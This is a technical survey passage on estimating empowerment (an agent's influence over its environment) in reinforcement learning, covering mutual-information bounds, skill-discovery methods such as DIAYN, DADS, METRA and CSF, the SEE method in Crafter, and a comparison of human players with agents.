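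In a simplified version of the argument, we draw N items from a large collection and never see the same one twice. The collection could be infinite, but one with a few times N² items would usually produce no repeats either. A reliable lower bound on the entropy must hold for the smaller collection too, so it can be only a little more than 2 log₂ N bits. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so a reliable lower bound on mutual information has the same limit.

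With a million samples, the limit is about 47 bits, far more than the few bits in a typical grid. But influence is conditional on the current state, so N counts only samples that start there. An agent that sees images may never visit exactly the same state twice. The estimate therefore relies on similar states behaving alike, which the theorem does not guarantee. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) uses a related result to argue that the number of samples needed for a high-confidence lower bound grows exponentially with the mutual information.

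The theorem assumes that we know nothing about either variable, but an agent knows how it chose its actions. A method that uses an inverse model can therefore calculate H(A|s) exactly, and only has to use samples to estimate H(A|S',s), the uncertainty about the action after seeing its result. McAllester and Stratos show that samples can give useful upper limits on an entropy, even though they can't guarantee large lower ones. An upper limit on H(A|S',s) is enough here, because subtracting it from H(A|s) gives a lower limit on the mutual information. Knowing how the actions were chosen is thus a substantial advantage over working from sampled pairs alone.

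Song and Ermon also tested whether the estimators satisfied basic rules of mutual information. One rule is that two independent copies of a pair of variables contain twice as much information as one. They estimated the information between an image and part of it, then did the same for two unrelated images and their parts together. The second estimate should have been double the first, but with MINE, InfoNCE and their own method it was hardly higher when the parts were large. If an agent's reward had a similar error, learning to operate a second, independent machine would add almost nothing to the reward.

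### Estimating influence from recorded data

All these methods measure what the agent's current behaviour achieves, and most need the agent to keep acting in its environment while the networks learn. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) set out to estimate potential empowerment from a fixed set of transitions, recorded from unknown policies and without skill labels.

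They defined influence through K skills with equal probability and a state S₊ at a random stopping time:

E_eff(π,s) = (1/K) Σ E[log₂ (p^z(s₊|s) / p̄(s₊|s))].

The sum is over the skills z, where p^z is the state occupancy of skill z and p̄ is the average occupancy of all K skills. The value is high when each skill leads to states that the others rarely visit.

To calculate it, we need to know only the occupancies. Empowerment has no recursive equation of its own, but occupancies do:

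p^z(s₊|s,a) = (1−γ)·1[s₊ = s] + γ E[p^z(s₊|s')].

The agent stops at once with probability 1−γ, and otherwise its chance of ending in s₊ is the same as if it had started in s'. The transitions can therefore come from any policy, because each one records where action a led, and the network predicts where the agent would end up if it followed skill z from there.

#### Training the occupancies and the skills

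Garg and colleagues trained one network for the occupancy after a given action and another for the occupancy when the skill chooses the action. Each training example paired a recorded transition with a possible destination, drawn at random from the recorded states. A random state is almost never the current one, so the first term of the equation would nearly always be missing. They therefore added a second set of examples in which the destination was the current state.

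The networks represent each state as a point in a 256-dimensional space, and each skill's occupancy as a Gaussian distribution over that space. The researchers can then draw samples from one skill's distribution and see how distinct it is from the others.

The policy step calculates how empowerment would change if one skill took a different action in the current state and all the skills then behaved as before. Training moves the policy towards actions that increase empowerment. A penalty keeps these actions close to the recorded ones, because the occupancy networks have no training data on other actions. All the components trained together for a million steps, with 50 skills and γ = 0.99. The effective empowerment of the final skills was the estimate of potential empowerment.

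They also had to add a little noise to the skills' actions. In a deterministic world, two skills whose paths never share a state are perfectly distinguishable, even if the paths are very close together. Every state that allowed 50 such paths would score γ log₂ 50, or 5.59 bits. With noise, nearby paths overlap, so the score reflects how far apart the skills end up. Changing the noise level a thousandfold made little difference to the average estimate in a maze.

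Imperfect skills make the estimate too low, but errors in the learned occupancies can make it too high or too low, so the method doesn't guarantee a lower bound.

#### The maps

Garg and colleagues tested the method on OGBench, a collection of simulated robot tasks with recorded data. They could not calculate the true values, so they judged the maps by whether high and low values were in sensible places.

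- In a maze with a four-legged robot, called an ant, the estimate was highest at the two junctions and low in corners and dead ends.
- When the ant had a ball, the estimate was highest right beside it, where the ant could dribble, approach or walk away. It dropped as soon as the ant kicked the ball out of reach, and rose again as the ant caught up.
- In a maze with teleporters, it collapsed at the entrances, which send the agent to a random exit.
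- For a robot arm with a cube, it rose as the gripper reached the cube, fell while the arm carried it, and rose again when the arm put it down. The gripper has to stay closed to hold the cube, which leaves the arm fewer options.

But the recordings can distort the maps. One set of recordings for the ant with the ball consisted of short fragments, and those near the ball mostly showed dribbling. When the researchers made the penalty for departing from recorded actions ten times larger, every skill dribbled near the ball, and the map showed low values where it should have peaked. Across the tasks, the penalty had to stay within a range of about one order of magnitude.

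They also adapted four earlier estimators to recorded data, but none gave a comparable map. An estimator based on the Donsker–Varadhan bound was virtually unbounded, as expected from the behaviour of its second term. A contrastive method, which subtracts a score based on the states alone, captured the broad pattern but was noisy. Another, which drew its mismatched actions from a learned imitation of the recorded policy, failed.

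The fourth, based on a skill-learning method called DADS, was close to its ceiling almost everywhere. The ceiling is log₂ K for K skills, which is 3.91 bits for the 15 skills used here. This version had no policy. Instead, a network sorted the recorded outcomes into 15 groups, chosen to be easy to tell apart. It can do this wherever outcomes vary, even if the agent could not have chosen between them, which probably explains why the estimates were close to the ceiling.

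The comparison somewhat favours the new method because three of the four alternatives measured the influence of single recorded actions, not of skills, and two of them used only seven mismatched examples at a time in training. Larger samples might have improved them.

### Rewarding the best point on a path

Garg and colleagues then used the estimate to help an agent explore. Adding it to the reward at every step would encourage the agent to stop at the first good junction, so they instead trained a network B(s,a) to predict the highest empowerment anywhere along the complete trajectory. Every step has this maximum as its target, including the steps after the peak. If the values along a path are 2, 5 and 1, the target is 5 for all three steps. This encourages the agent to pass through the junction without penalising it for going on into a dead end where the goal might be.

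The researchers trained an agent to reach goals, rewarding it only when it arrived, and added a bonus of βB to its objective, where β is a weight. The bonus faded to zero halfway through training. Agents with and without the bonus could also learn from the recorded data.

The experiments covered nine combinations of task and dataset, with five training runs each. The bonus improved on the basic agent in five combinations: both datasets for the cube, two of the three for the ant maze, and one of the two for the teleporter maze. Performance was about the same in the other four. Adding the bonus to random network distillation, which rewards novelty, also improved results on the cube and in both mazes. Adding it to SUPE, which explores with skills learned from recordings, helped the agent learn faster on the cube and in the ant maze.

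These gains are probably real but somewhat overstated, because the researchers tried several values of β for each combination and reported the best. On the cube, the lowest weight helped only slightly. The most informative failure was the ant with the ball. Its map was among the clearest, with a sharp peak at the ball, but the bonus didn't help the ant get the ball to the goal. An agent can use an accurate estimate of influence to find where it has options, but the task may depend on choosing the right one.

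### Choosing an estimator

The choice depends mostly on what the agent can try for itself and how much influence it is likely to have.

| Setting | Suitable estimator | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete actions that the agent can try freely | Inverse model | Scores too low where the decoder has little experience |
| Complicated actions that a decoder handles badly | InfoNCE, with alternatives from the same state | Places above log₂ K look alike |
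| A few bits of influence and large batches | Donsker–Varadhan bound | Wild estimates as influence grows |
| Recorded data only | Learned occupancies | Wrong where the data show only one behaviour |
| Smooth movement and small pushes | Gaussian channel | Wrong where the effects are not linear |

For most agents that learn by acting, the inverse model is the sensible first choice. It requires no mismatched pairs, it uses the agent's known policy, and when it errs, it usually underestimates influence. If skills replace actions, the same bound leads to a classifier that predicts which skill produced a state.

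Any method is worth testing first on cases with a known answer. A screen of random noise should score 0 on transitions the network has not seen in training. A ten-way switch should score 3.32 bits, and two such independent switches that the agent can set together should score 6.64 bits. With a batch of 64, InfoNCE would fail the last test even with a perfect network, because its estimate cannot exceed the log of the batch size, which is 6 bits.

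## Learning skills that can be told apart by their effects

Since 2016, most researchers who train agents to maximise influence have replaced raw actions with a skill code z, and the inverse model with a classifier that predicts the skill. Gregor and colleagues gave two reasons for the change, besides the ability of skills to react to chance events. First, many action sequences end in the same state, so an agent has far fewer distinguishable skills to learn than sequences. Second, if the code is a list of numbers, similar codes can come to produce similar behaviour, so a planner only has to pick a rough region of codes. A trained skill is also a policy that a second policy can call as if it were a single action.

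### The training loop

The agent repeats four steps:

1. Draw a code z at random, usually from a fixed uniform distribution p(z), and keep it for the whole episode.
2. Act according to the policy π(a|s,z).
3. Train a classifier q(z|s) to guess the code from the states the agent reached.
4. Give the policy the reward r = log₂ q(z|s) − log₂ p(z), and adjust it by reinforcement learning.

The average reward is the same variational lower bound as before, with skills in place of actions. With N equally likely skills, the reward is log₂ N + log₂ q(z|s). Gregor and colleagues used 30 skills in their first experiment, so the maximum reward was log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits. If the classifier gives the true skill a probability of 0.9, the reward is log₂(0.9 × 30), or 4.75 bits. If it cannot tell the skills apart and gives each a probability of 1/30, the reward is 0.

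At first all the skills behave alike, but small accidental differences grow. Suppose there are four skills, and skill 1 ends in the north room 40% of the time while the others each end there 20% of the time. When the agent ends in that room, a good classifier gives skill 1 a probability of 0.4 and each of the others 0.2. Skill 1 then earns 0.68 bits for going north and the others lose 0.32 bits, so skill 1 goes there more often and the others less. If each skill ends up with its own room, they all earn 2 bits.

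This loop maximises effective empowerment, usually from a fixed set of starting states, so it does not reward the agent for finding better ones.

### Variational intrinsic control, DIAYN and DADS

The early methods differ mainly in which variables' mutual information they maximise. Variational intrinsic control, by Gregor and colleagues, uses I(Z;S_T|S₀), the mutual information between the skill and its final state, given its starting state. In a grid where one step in five pushed the agent in a random direction, the agent learned 30 skills, each of which took it to a different small area.

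That experiment used a simple linear model. Training failed with neural networks because the reward kept changing while the policy was learning from it. The researchers got it to work by holding the reward fixed while the policy learned, and holding the policy fixed while they updated the reward. With continuous codes, only some runs succeeded.

They therefore built a second version, in which the actions serve as the code. One network estimates the probability of each action from what the agent has seen so far, and another estimates it using the final observation as well. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the two. In a 6-by-6 grid with three blocks to push, the agent learned to bring about roughly 1,200 distinguishable outcomes in 15 moves. It first learned to reach different places, and later to move the blocks. But *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) shows that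 this version's reward is biased when chance affects the outcome. The estimate of 45.9 reachable states in the four-room grid with random pushes came from this version, so it is less reliable than the figures for grids without noise.

DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", is a method that Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues published in 2018. Its classifier guesses the skill from every state along the path, not only the last one, and its objective is

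I(Z;S) + H(A|S,Z).

The second term rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible while remaining recognisable. *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018) points out that the objective also reduces the mutual information between skills and actions in a given state. The agent must therefore make its skills recognisable by the states they lead to, and gains nothing from different actions that lead to the same states.

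In *Intrinsically motivated option learning*, Božić, Tadić and Nikolić (2022) trained DIAYN with 50 skills on several simulated bodies. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, most of the skills kept the robot upright. In one it strode forward, in another it tiptoed in place, and in others it hopped backwards. On Half Cheetah, a two-legged runner, none of the 50 skills did anything useful. The body held a fixed pose for the whole episode, sometimes lying on its back, and the classifier could distinguish the poses almost perfectly.

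The difference probably comes from what happens after a fall. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so skills that make it fall early all look much the same, and the agent has to keep it upright to make them distinguishable. A Half Cheetah episode continues after a fall, and 17 numbers describe the body's state, so 50 skills can easily be told apart by the pose in which the robot lies still.

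DADS ("Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills"), which Archit Sharma and colleagues published in 2020, uses I(Z;S'|S), the information between the skill and the next state, given the current one. Skills score well only if they do different things from the same state. If one skill always stays in the kitchen and another always stays in the garden, DIAYN's I(Z;S) is 1 bit, because the location identifies the skill, but I(Z;S'|S) is 0, because the current location already predicts the next state.

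DADS also uses a forward model. Instead of a classifier, it trains q(s'|s,z) to predict the next state from the current state and the skill. An agent can use this model to plan a sequence of skills, but predicting a whole camera image at every step takes a lot of computation. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) left DADS out of its tests with images for that reason. In its tests on Half Cheetah and the four-legged Ant, where the agent received positions and speeds directly, the skills from both DADS and DIAYN left large parts of the space unexplored.

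Researchers now use these methods mainly as baselines. New work usually starts from METRA or a later method, contrastive successor features.

### Why distinguishable skills stop exploring

With 50 skills, the reward for making skills recognisable can't exceed log₂ 50, or about 5.64 bits. The Half Cheetah can reach this maximum with 50 slightly different poses, so it would get no more reward for learning to run to 50 places far apart.

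Adding more codes raises the maximum but doesn't solve the problem, because mutual information doesn't depend on distance. If all distances were ten times larger, a position would identify the skill equally well. An agent whose skills are already easy to tell apart therefore gains nothing by travelling further.

The classifier adds to the problem by discouraging the agent from entering new states. Božić and colleagues restate a calculation from *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020), by Víctor Campos and colleagues, that shows why. In a familiar state, the classifier gives the correct skill a probability of 1, so the reward is log₂ N. In a new state, the best one can expect is that it gives every skill a probability of 1/N, so the reward is log₂(1/N) + log₂ N, or 0. With 50 skills, moving from a familiar state to a new one therefore lowers the reward by 5.64 bits a step. The reward could recover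 once the classifier had learned the new state, but the agent rarely stays long enough for that to happen.

In Campos and colleagues' maze, DIAYN's skills didn't take the agent out of the first room. They covered about as much ground as random movement would, and the agent had divided that ground among them. Gregor and colleagues had already reported the same difficulty with their first algorithm, which was partly why they built the second.

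Božić and colleagues disagree about the cause. They argue that the reward of 0 is not a mistake, because an agent seeking influence should prefer states where it knows what it can do and be indifferent to unknown ones. They instead blame two of DIAYN's simplifications: the fixed uniform distribution of skills and the rule that each skill runs for a whole episode. If skills could follow one another within an episode, every skill that started with the Half Cheetah stuck on its back would look the same, and the reward would fall. This explanation is plausible for poses the body can't get out of, but they didn't test it. It also wouldn't explain the maze, where nothing trapped the agent in the first room.

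One remedy is to add a bonus for exploring, as D. J. Strouse and colleagues did in *Learning More Skills through Optimistic Exploration* (2022). But the two rewards can conflict, because a bonus for new states favours skills that spread out, while the classifier's reward favours skills that stay in separate regions. In *AMPED*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They calculated how each reward would change the policy network and counted the samples in which a small step that improved one reward would make the other worse. The rewards conflicted in 99.97% of samples on two simulated walking robots and 78% on a robot arm. Their method removes the conflicting part of one change before combining it with the other.

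### Distance measured in time steps

METRA, by Park, Rybkin and Levine, replaces the KL divergence in mutual information with the Wasserstein distance. Mutual information uses the KL divergence to measure how far the joint distribution p(s,z) is from p(s)p(z), the distribution there would be if skills and states were unrelated. The KL divergence compares probabilities and ignores how far apart the states are. The Wasserstein distance is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving probability further takes more effort. METRA defines the distance between two states as the smallest number of time steps an agent needs to get from one to the other.

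They simplify this to a form that an agent can learn. A network φ places each state on a map with only a few dimensions, and the skill z is a direction on that map. The agent maximises

E[Σ (φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t))·z],

subject to the rule that a single time step can move it by at most one unit on the map:

‖φ(s') − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1.

Each term is the reward for one step and is large when the agent moves a long way in the skill's direction. The intermediate positions cancel in the sum, leaving (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z, the total distance covered in that direction.

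In an episode of 200 steps, a skill that takes 3 steps to reach a pose and then holds it can receive a total reward of at most 3, while a skill that runs in a straight line throughout can receive up to 200. DIAYN with 50 skills would give either skill up to 5.64 bits at every step.

The map has only two dimensions, so it can't represent every combination of joint angles. Training uses them for the differences between states that take longest to cross, which for a walking robot usually means its position on the floor. Park, Rybkin and Levine compare this to principal component analysis, which summarises data by the directions in which they vary most.

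The researchers compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five environments, using eight training runs for most measurements. METRA covered the most ground in most environments, and it was the only method that learned to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid around using camera images alone. An earlier method, LSD, which maximises straight-line distance between states, learned to move when it received the body's coordinates but failed with images, where pixel differences are a poor measure of how far the robot has gone. This supports METRA's choice to measure distance in time steps. However, the researchers coloured the floor so that the agent could work out its location from the images.

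METRA's advantage over DIAYN extends to handling objects. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) used each method to supply the initial skills for a larger system. On a box-closing task, the system succeeded 94% of the time with METRA's skills and 79% with DIAYN's.

METRA's map has a weakness where movement is easier in one direction than the other. Falling off a ledge might take one step and climbing back up might take fifty, but distance on the map is the same both ways. Because the fall takes one step, the top and bottom can be at most one unit apart, so the agent earns very little reward for learning to climb.

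### The case that it is still mutual information

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, argue that METRA's success doesn't require the Wasserstein distance. They begin with a standard lower bound on the information between a skill and a single transition:

I(S,S';Z) ≥ E[(φ(s') − φ(s))·z] − E[ln E_z′ exp((φ(s') − φ(s))·z′)].

The first term is METRA's objective. The second compares each movement with randomly drawn codes z′ and subtracts more when the movement closely matches some of them. METRA lacks the second term but limits how far one step can move the agent.

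Zheng and colleagues show that METRA's limit on step length and the term subtracted in the information bound have nearly the same effect. METRA's training enforces the limit only on average, so individual steps can exceed one unit. They proved that the average squared length should settle at exactly 1, and measured 0.9884 on the Ant after 20 million steps. For short movements, the subtracted term is approximately the squared length divided by 2d, where d is the number of dimensions. With two dimensions the predicted factor is 0.25, and they measured 0.23. When they trained METRA's map with the information bound instead, the Ant covered as much ground as before.

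Contrastive successor features (CSF) is a simpler method than METRA. It learns the map from the information bound and trains a network to predict the total future movement on the map. Multiplying that prediction by z gives the value of an action for any skill. CSF removes three of the settings that METRA requires and adds one.

In exploration, CSF matched the best earlier method on four of six tasks, with ten training runs per task. It did much better than METRA on Robobin, where a robot arm pushes objects, and worse on the four-legged robot. When the agent had to reach a goal and stay there, CSF was ahead on the Ant and somewhat behind on the four-legged robot, the humanoid and a kitchen task. Overall, the two methods performed about equally well. Neither worked consistently in MiniHack, a game of rooms and corridors whose layout changes every episode.

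However, CSF, like METRA, rewards the policy with only the first term of the mutual information bound. When Zheng and colleagues put the second term, which they call the "anti-exploration term", back into the reward, CSF failed to discover skills. Suppose the map has two dimensions and the agent moves exactly in the skill's direction. A movement of length 1 gives a reward of 1 without the second term and 0.76 with it. Doubling the movement raises these rewards to 2 and 1.18. The full bound levels off once the skill is easy to recognise, which is the same problem that DIAYN had.

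Mutual information is therefore enough for learning the map, without the Wasserstein distance, but the policy needs a reward that keeps growing with distance, as Park, Rybkin and Levine argued. Zheng and colleagues describe that reward as a lower bound on a difference between two mutual informations, so it is still information-theoretic but no longer measures influence alone.

Performance collapsed when the researchers replaced the score, a product of movement and direction, with other formulas for the same kind of bound. Both methods are also sensitive to the number of dimensions in the skill code, though METRA is less so, and the researchers chose that number separately for each environment.

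### What the learned representations keep

A network that recognises skills has to pick out the parts of the state that the agent's behaviour affects. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* examines what the network learns about the environment by doing this. It divides the classifier q(z|s₀,s₊) into a forward representation, which describes the starting state by what the agent can bring about from there, and a backward representation, which describes the later state by which skills lead to it.

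Forward and backward representations can differ greatly. Suppose an agent walks up to a door that is open or locked with equal probability. The agent reaches both states in the same way, so their backward representations are the same. It has more options when the door is open, so their forward representations differ. In a small example, forcing the two representations to group states identically reduced the agent's empowerment from 1 bit to 0.

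The paper also proves that an agent can maximise empowerment while ignoring anything that it can't affect and that doesn't affect what it can do. For example, it could ignore a flickering screen on the wall, but not weather that makes the floor slippery. To test this, the researchers added random numbers to the states of a maze and the Ant, and random pixels to images of a kitchen. The learned representation varied at least 1,000 times as much with the relevant parts of the state as with the noise. Agents that then learned a task from this representation earned substantially more reward than agents that learned directly from the noisy states.

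This is good evidence that skill learning can filter out noise, but it supports the theory only indirectly. The experiments used METRA because Zheng and colleagues had shown that it is equivalent to maximising mutual information, but that equivalence holds approximately for the map and not for the policy's reward. The proof also requires the network to discard all unnecessary information, although in practice much larger networks ignored the noise too.

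### Skills that fail away from the starting point

In METRA's training on a walking robot, every episode starts in the same place. Jongchan Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* that this can make the skills unreliable elsewhere. When the robot started somewhere else, the same skill code no longer produced the same path. The policy had learned to walk in a certain direction from certain coordinates, although walking shouldn't depend on coordinates.

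Their method, GenDa, keeps METRA's map but changes what the policy receives. A second network compresses the state while leaving out whatever the map already represents, which is mostly the robot's location. The policy then has to rely on the skill code and on the state of its own body. To compare methods, the researchers froze the skills and trained a controller to reach a goal by choosing among them. These are the success rates, averaged over four runs:

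| Body and starting position | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, fixed start | 35% | 52% | 83% |
| Humanoid, random start | 8% | 4% | 68% |
| Four-legged robot, fixed start | 50% | 81% | 78% |
| Four-legged robot, random start | 1% | 4% | 35% |

On the four-legged robot, METRA's skills are as good as GenDa's from the usual start but nearly useless from a random one. The controllers trained for only 20,000 steps, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

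GenDa also needs less experience. Agents usually store past episodes, each labelled with the skill code in use at the time, and learn from them repeatedly. But the map changes during training. A code that once meant north may later mean east, so an old episode that went north now has the wrong label. GenDa replaces the label with the direction in which the episode went on the current map:

z_new = (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) / ‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖.

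The network could make every label correct by mapping all episodes to the same direction, so a penalty keeps the directions spread out. After 2 million steps of skill learning, a fifth of the full training, GenDa's humanoid reached the goal 73% of the time from the fixed start and 77% from random ones. Both rates are higher than METRA's and CSF's in the table.

GenDa inherits METRA's preference for large movements, which Jongchan Park and colleagues say makes it harder to learn the small, precise ones needed to handle objects. Wayfarer, the method in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), aims to make skills useful by learning them at the same time as a task, so that the task influences which skills the agent develops.

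Learning a skill that works from any state doesn't determine the best state to start it from. Ji and colleagues therefore add a second policy that runs before a skill begins and takes the agent to states where its skills are easy to tell apart.

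## Open-ended games: what influence-seeking agents and people do

In an open-ended game, a player can gather, build, fight or wander, and no single task defines success. Such games are a natural test for a reward based on influence because each new tool or material gives the player more options. Until recently, agents that sought potential empowerment mostly operated in small grids and block worlds or controlled fairly simple bodies. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues trained such agents in larger environments with a method called Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE).

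### Two policies in one episode

An agent can estimate the potential empowerment of a state by trying out its skills there. If a classifier can tell the skills apart by where they lead, the agent has at least that much influence. SEE therefore trains two policies. The skill policy learns distinguishable skills, and the potential policy learns to reach states where those skills score well. Both act in every training episode:

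1. The potential policy controls the agent for 100 steps.
2. The agent records the state it has reached, s₀, and draws a skill code z, which is a random direction.
3. The skill policy carries out that skill for the rest of the episode, which is 300 steps in the robot tasks and up to 900 in the game Crafter.
4. A classifier learns to recognise the code from a starting state and a later one.

The skill policy's reward builds on contrastive successor features and uses the same kind of map φ. The score

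f(s₀,s',z) = z·(φ(s') − φ(s₀)) / 0.1

is high when the agent has moved in the skill's direction since the switch. The reward is

r = f(s₀,s',z) − λ ln E_z′[exp f(s₀,s',z′)],

where the second term averages over randomly drawn codes z′. With λ at 1, the discounted average of this reward is a lower bound on the influence that the skills achieve from s₀. With λ at 0, the reward encourages the agent to explore but is no longer an estimate of influence. Ji and colleagues keep λ at 0 for the first 30% of training, raise it steadily to 1 over the next 50%, and leave it there.

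The potential policy's reward for being in state s is the average value of eight randomly drawn skills:

Ê(s) = ⅛ Σ V(s,z_k),

where V(s,z) is a network's prediction of the discounted reward that skill z would earn if it started in s.

The mid-episode switch matters because skills that always start in the same place can be unreliable elsewhere. In SEE, the potential policy takes the agent to new places, where it practises the skills. Their values then become a better guide for the potential policy. Ji and colleagues prove that the skills' influence never falls from one round of training to the next if the classifier is perfect and every update improves the policy. They acknowledge that neural networks don't meet these conditions.

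### An ant, a ball and three blocks

The first test used the four-legged ant in a walled arena with a ball. When the reward used all 42 numbers describing the ant and the ball, the potential policy moved the ant from a corner to the middle of the arena and kept it there, and the skills then sent it out in all directions. When the reward used only the ball's position, the potential policy moved the ant to the ball, and the skills made it kick and dribble the ball in different directions.

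The two versions show how strongly the choice of counted variables can affect behaviour. The skills are better evidence of this than the potential policy. In the second version, the ball lay in the middle of the arena and the ant started four-fifths of the way there, so the potential policy's walk to the ball was almost the same as a walk to the centre. The skills included dribbling the ball, which an agent would have had no reason to do if its reward did not depend on the ball.

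In the third task, a robot gripper was in a small play area with three cubes in a corner, and only the cubes' positions counted. The potential policy moved the gripper behind the cubes and kept it there. The skills then knocked the cubes in different directions. Ji and colleagues describe this as gathering empowerment and then spending it. Their estimate of empowerment rises while the potential policy is in control and falls as a skill uses up some of the options.

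SEE was compared with two earlier methods for potential empowerment, Mohamed and Rezende's and Latent-GCE by Zhao and colleagues. When all variables counted, the ant barely moved under either method. When only the ball counted, neither method reliably brought the ant to it, and when Latent-GCE did, the ant sometimes kicked the ball into a corner, where the ant could do little with it. Both methods disturbed the cubes but did not keep the gripper near them.

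No complete code was available for either older method, so Ji and colleagues wrote their own versions. These reproduced the results Zhao and colleagues had reported on a pendulum and a ball in a box, which suggests they are faithful. The comparison is still somewhat uneven. Both older methods use fixed action sequences, and Ji and colleagues shortened those for Mohamed and Rezende's method to 30 steps because training was unstable. An ant can't get far in 30 steps, so many parts of a large arena probably scored about the same.

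### Gathering, building and surviving in Crafter

Crafter is a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The player explores a randomly generated map, eats, drinks and sleeps to stay alive, collects materials, makes tools and fights zombies and skeletons. The game lists 22 achievements, many of which depend on others. For example, a player needs wood to make a crafting table, and a table to make a pickaxe. Ji and colleagues used a fast version called Craftax-Classic, in which the agent receives 1,345 numbers at each step and chooses among 17 actions. Its reward did not include the achievements.

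After a billion steps, SEE's agent unlocked seven or eight achievements per episode. The best earlier agent trained only on an intrinsic reward had unlocked about 5.5 with the same amount of training in a 2026 study by Faisal Mohamed and colleagues. SEE's result is an average over five training runs, each tested in 128 new worlds, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck.

However, SEE had some extra experience. To train the classifier in Crafter, Ji and colleagues copied the state at the switch and ran new skills from the copy, so a billion counted steps required about 1.9 billion simulated ones. The copying also limits the method, since nobody can copy the state of a real robot and its surroundings.

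The researchers describe four kinds of behaviour, with different amounts of evidence for each:

- **Gathering and tool use.** In an example episode, the potential policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From there, different skills made a pickaxe, planted a sapling, collected stone, built a furnace, slept or defeated an enemy. The illustrations come from one training run, but the achievement counts from all five runs support the general pattern.
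- **Building.** Early in training, the agent surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables, which Ji and colleagues call a house. They show similar structures from all five runs, but they selected the episodes and don't report how often the agent built.
- **Defence.** The agent dodged and killed zombies and skeletons. The examples come from one run.
- **Survival.** A dead agent has no influence, so staying alive should increase its reward. An agent that the researchers rewarded only for staying alive did not learn the more complex crafting, so SEE's agent was not merely surviving. But they don't report how long it lived.

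These achievements are modest compared with those of current AI agents that have an explicit goal. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents told to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. They succeeded in just over 27 hours, after 605 deaths. Those agents could write programs and plan in language, while SEE's agent started with no knowledge of its game and had no goal to work towards.

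#### How much the inventory decides

In Crafter, Ji and colleagues counted only the agent's inventory of six materials and six tools, which gives the agent a good deal of guidance. Twelve of the 22 achievements consist of obtaining one of these items, and another four involve placing a table, a furnace, a stone or a plant, which uses up items. So 16 of the achievements change the inventory. The other six are eating a cow, eating a plant, drinking, sleeping and waking, and defeating each of the two kinds of enemy.

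Even with this guidance, the agent has to discover for itself that a table makes a pickaxe possible. The reward favours the ability to bring about different inventories, not a full inventory in itself. The agent also unlocked some of the achievements that don't change the inventory. But a reward for influence over the map, or over every variable in the game, might have produced a quite different agent. Ji and colleagues did not run that comparison in Crafter, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over earlier methods comes from SEE and how much from the choice of variables.

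The inventory also makes the houses harder to interpret. The agent builds them from saplings and wood, so each piece it places changes its inventory. The walls may be there to keep zombies out, or they may be a by-product of the agent practising using up its materials. Ji and colleagues favour the first explanation because the agent built at night, when enemies appear. Counting how often it built with no enemies nearby would help to distinguish the two.

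#### What each part of the method contributes

To find out which parts of SEE matter, Ji and colleagues removed or changed them one at a time, usually with three training runs for each variant:

| Change | Robot tasks | Crafter |
|---|---|---|
| No switch within the episode | Potential policy doesn't reach the centre or reliably reach the blocks | Potential policy unlocks few achievements |
| Classifier trained only on skills from their true starting states | Fails with all 42 variables counted, works when fewer count | Standard method |
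| Classifier trained on pairs of states from anywhere along a path | Standard method | Many achievements, but the influence estimate collapses |
| More flexible classifier | Worse, and the ball barely moves | Less stable training |
| λ at 1 from the start | Little change | Far fewer achievements |
| λ at 0 throughout | Little change | More than nine achievements, but no valid estimate of influence |

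The more flexible classifier gave higher estimates of the ant's influence than the standard one did, although the ant behaved less usefully. When only the ball was counted, the ball reached 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training, compared with 539 under standard SEE.

The results for λ in Crafter cast doubt on the claim that influence produces the behaviour. The reward that led to the most achievements is not an estimate of influence, and the reward that was a proper lower bound throughout did much worse. Even the standard method's result after a billion steps comes from a mixture of the two, because λ had reached only 0.4 by then. λ was 0 for the first 600 million steps, so if the agent built its houses in that period, it was not yet learning from a true measure of influence. An agent has to find iron before it can have much influence over an inventory of iron tools, and the proper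 bound probably did badly because it discourages exploration, as Zheng and colleagues had found with contrastive successor features.

### Adults and children in the same game

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du et al., 2025) examined whether people who got further in the game Crafter also had more influence. The analysis covered 24 adults and 26 children aged eight or over, who watched a short video about the controls and played for up to 20 minutes. They saw no score and had no assigned goal. The researchers simplified the game slightly by lengthening the days and removing five advanced actions.

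For comparison, three kinds of agent were trained for a million steps each. One was rewarded for novelty, another for visiting varied states, and the third for unlocking achievements and staying healthy. None was rewarded for empowerment. Adults scored higher than both agents with intrinsic rewards on every measure of exploration. The agents needed more than 100 times as many steps as the human players to reach similar scores.

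The researchers then calculated three quantities for each player:

- Entropy was the variety of states the player visited.
- Information gain was the average novelty of the player's actions, which falls as the player repeats the same action in the same state.
- Empowerment was the one-step channel capacity of each state, added up over all states.

The researchers calculated the capacity with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, using a table of what had happened when the player tried each action. If the player had never tried an action in a state, they treated all results as equally likely, which gives a low value. They therefore call the quantity the player's "experienced empowerment". A state consisted of what the player was facing, the contents of the inventory and any improvement in health, food, water or energy. They left out moves from place to place.

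Both adults and children who unlocked more achievements tended to have higher entropy and empowerment. Information gain was not significantly related to achievements. Entropy rose quickly at first, then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a reward for variety might help most at the beginning, when there is still much to see, and a reward for control later.

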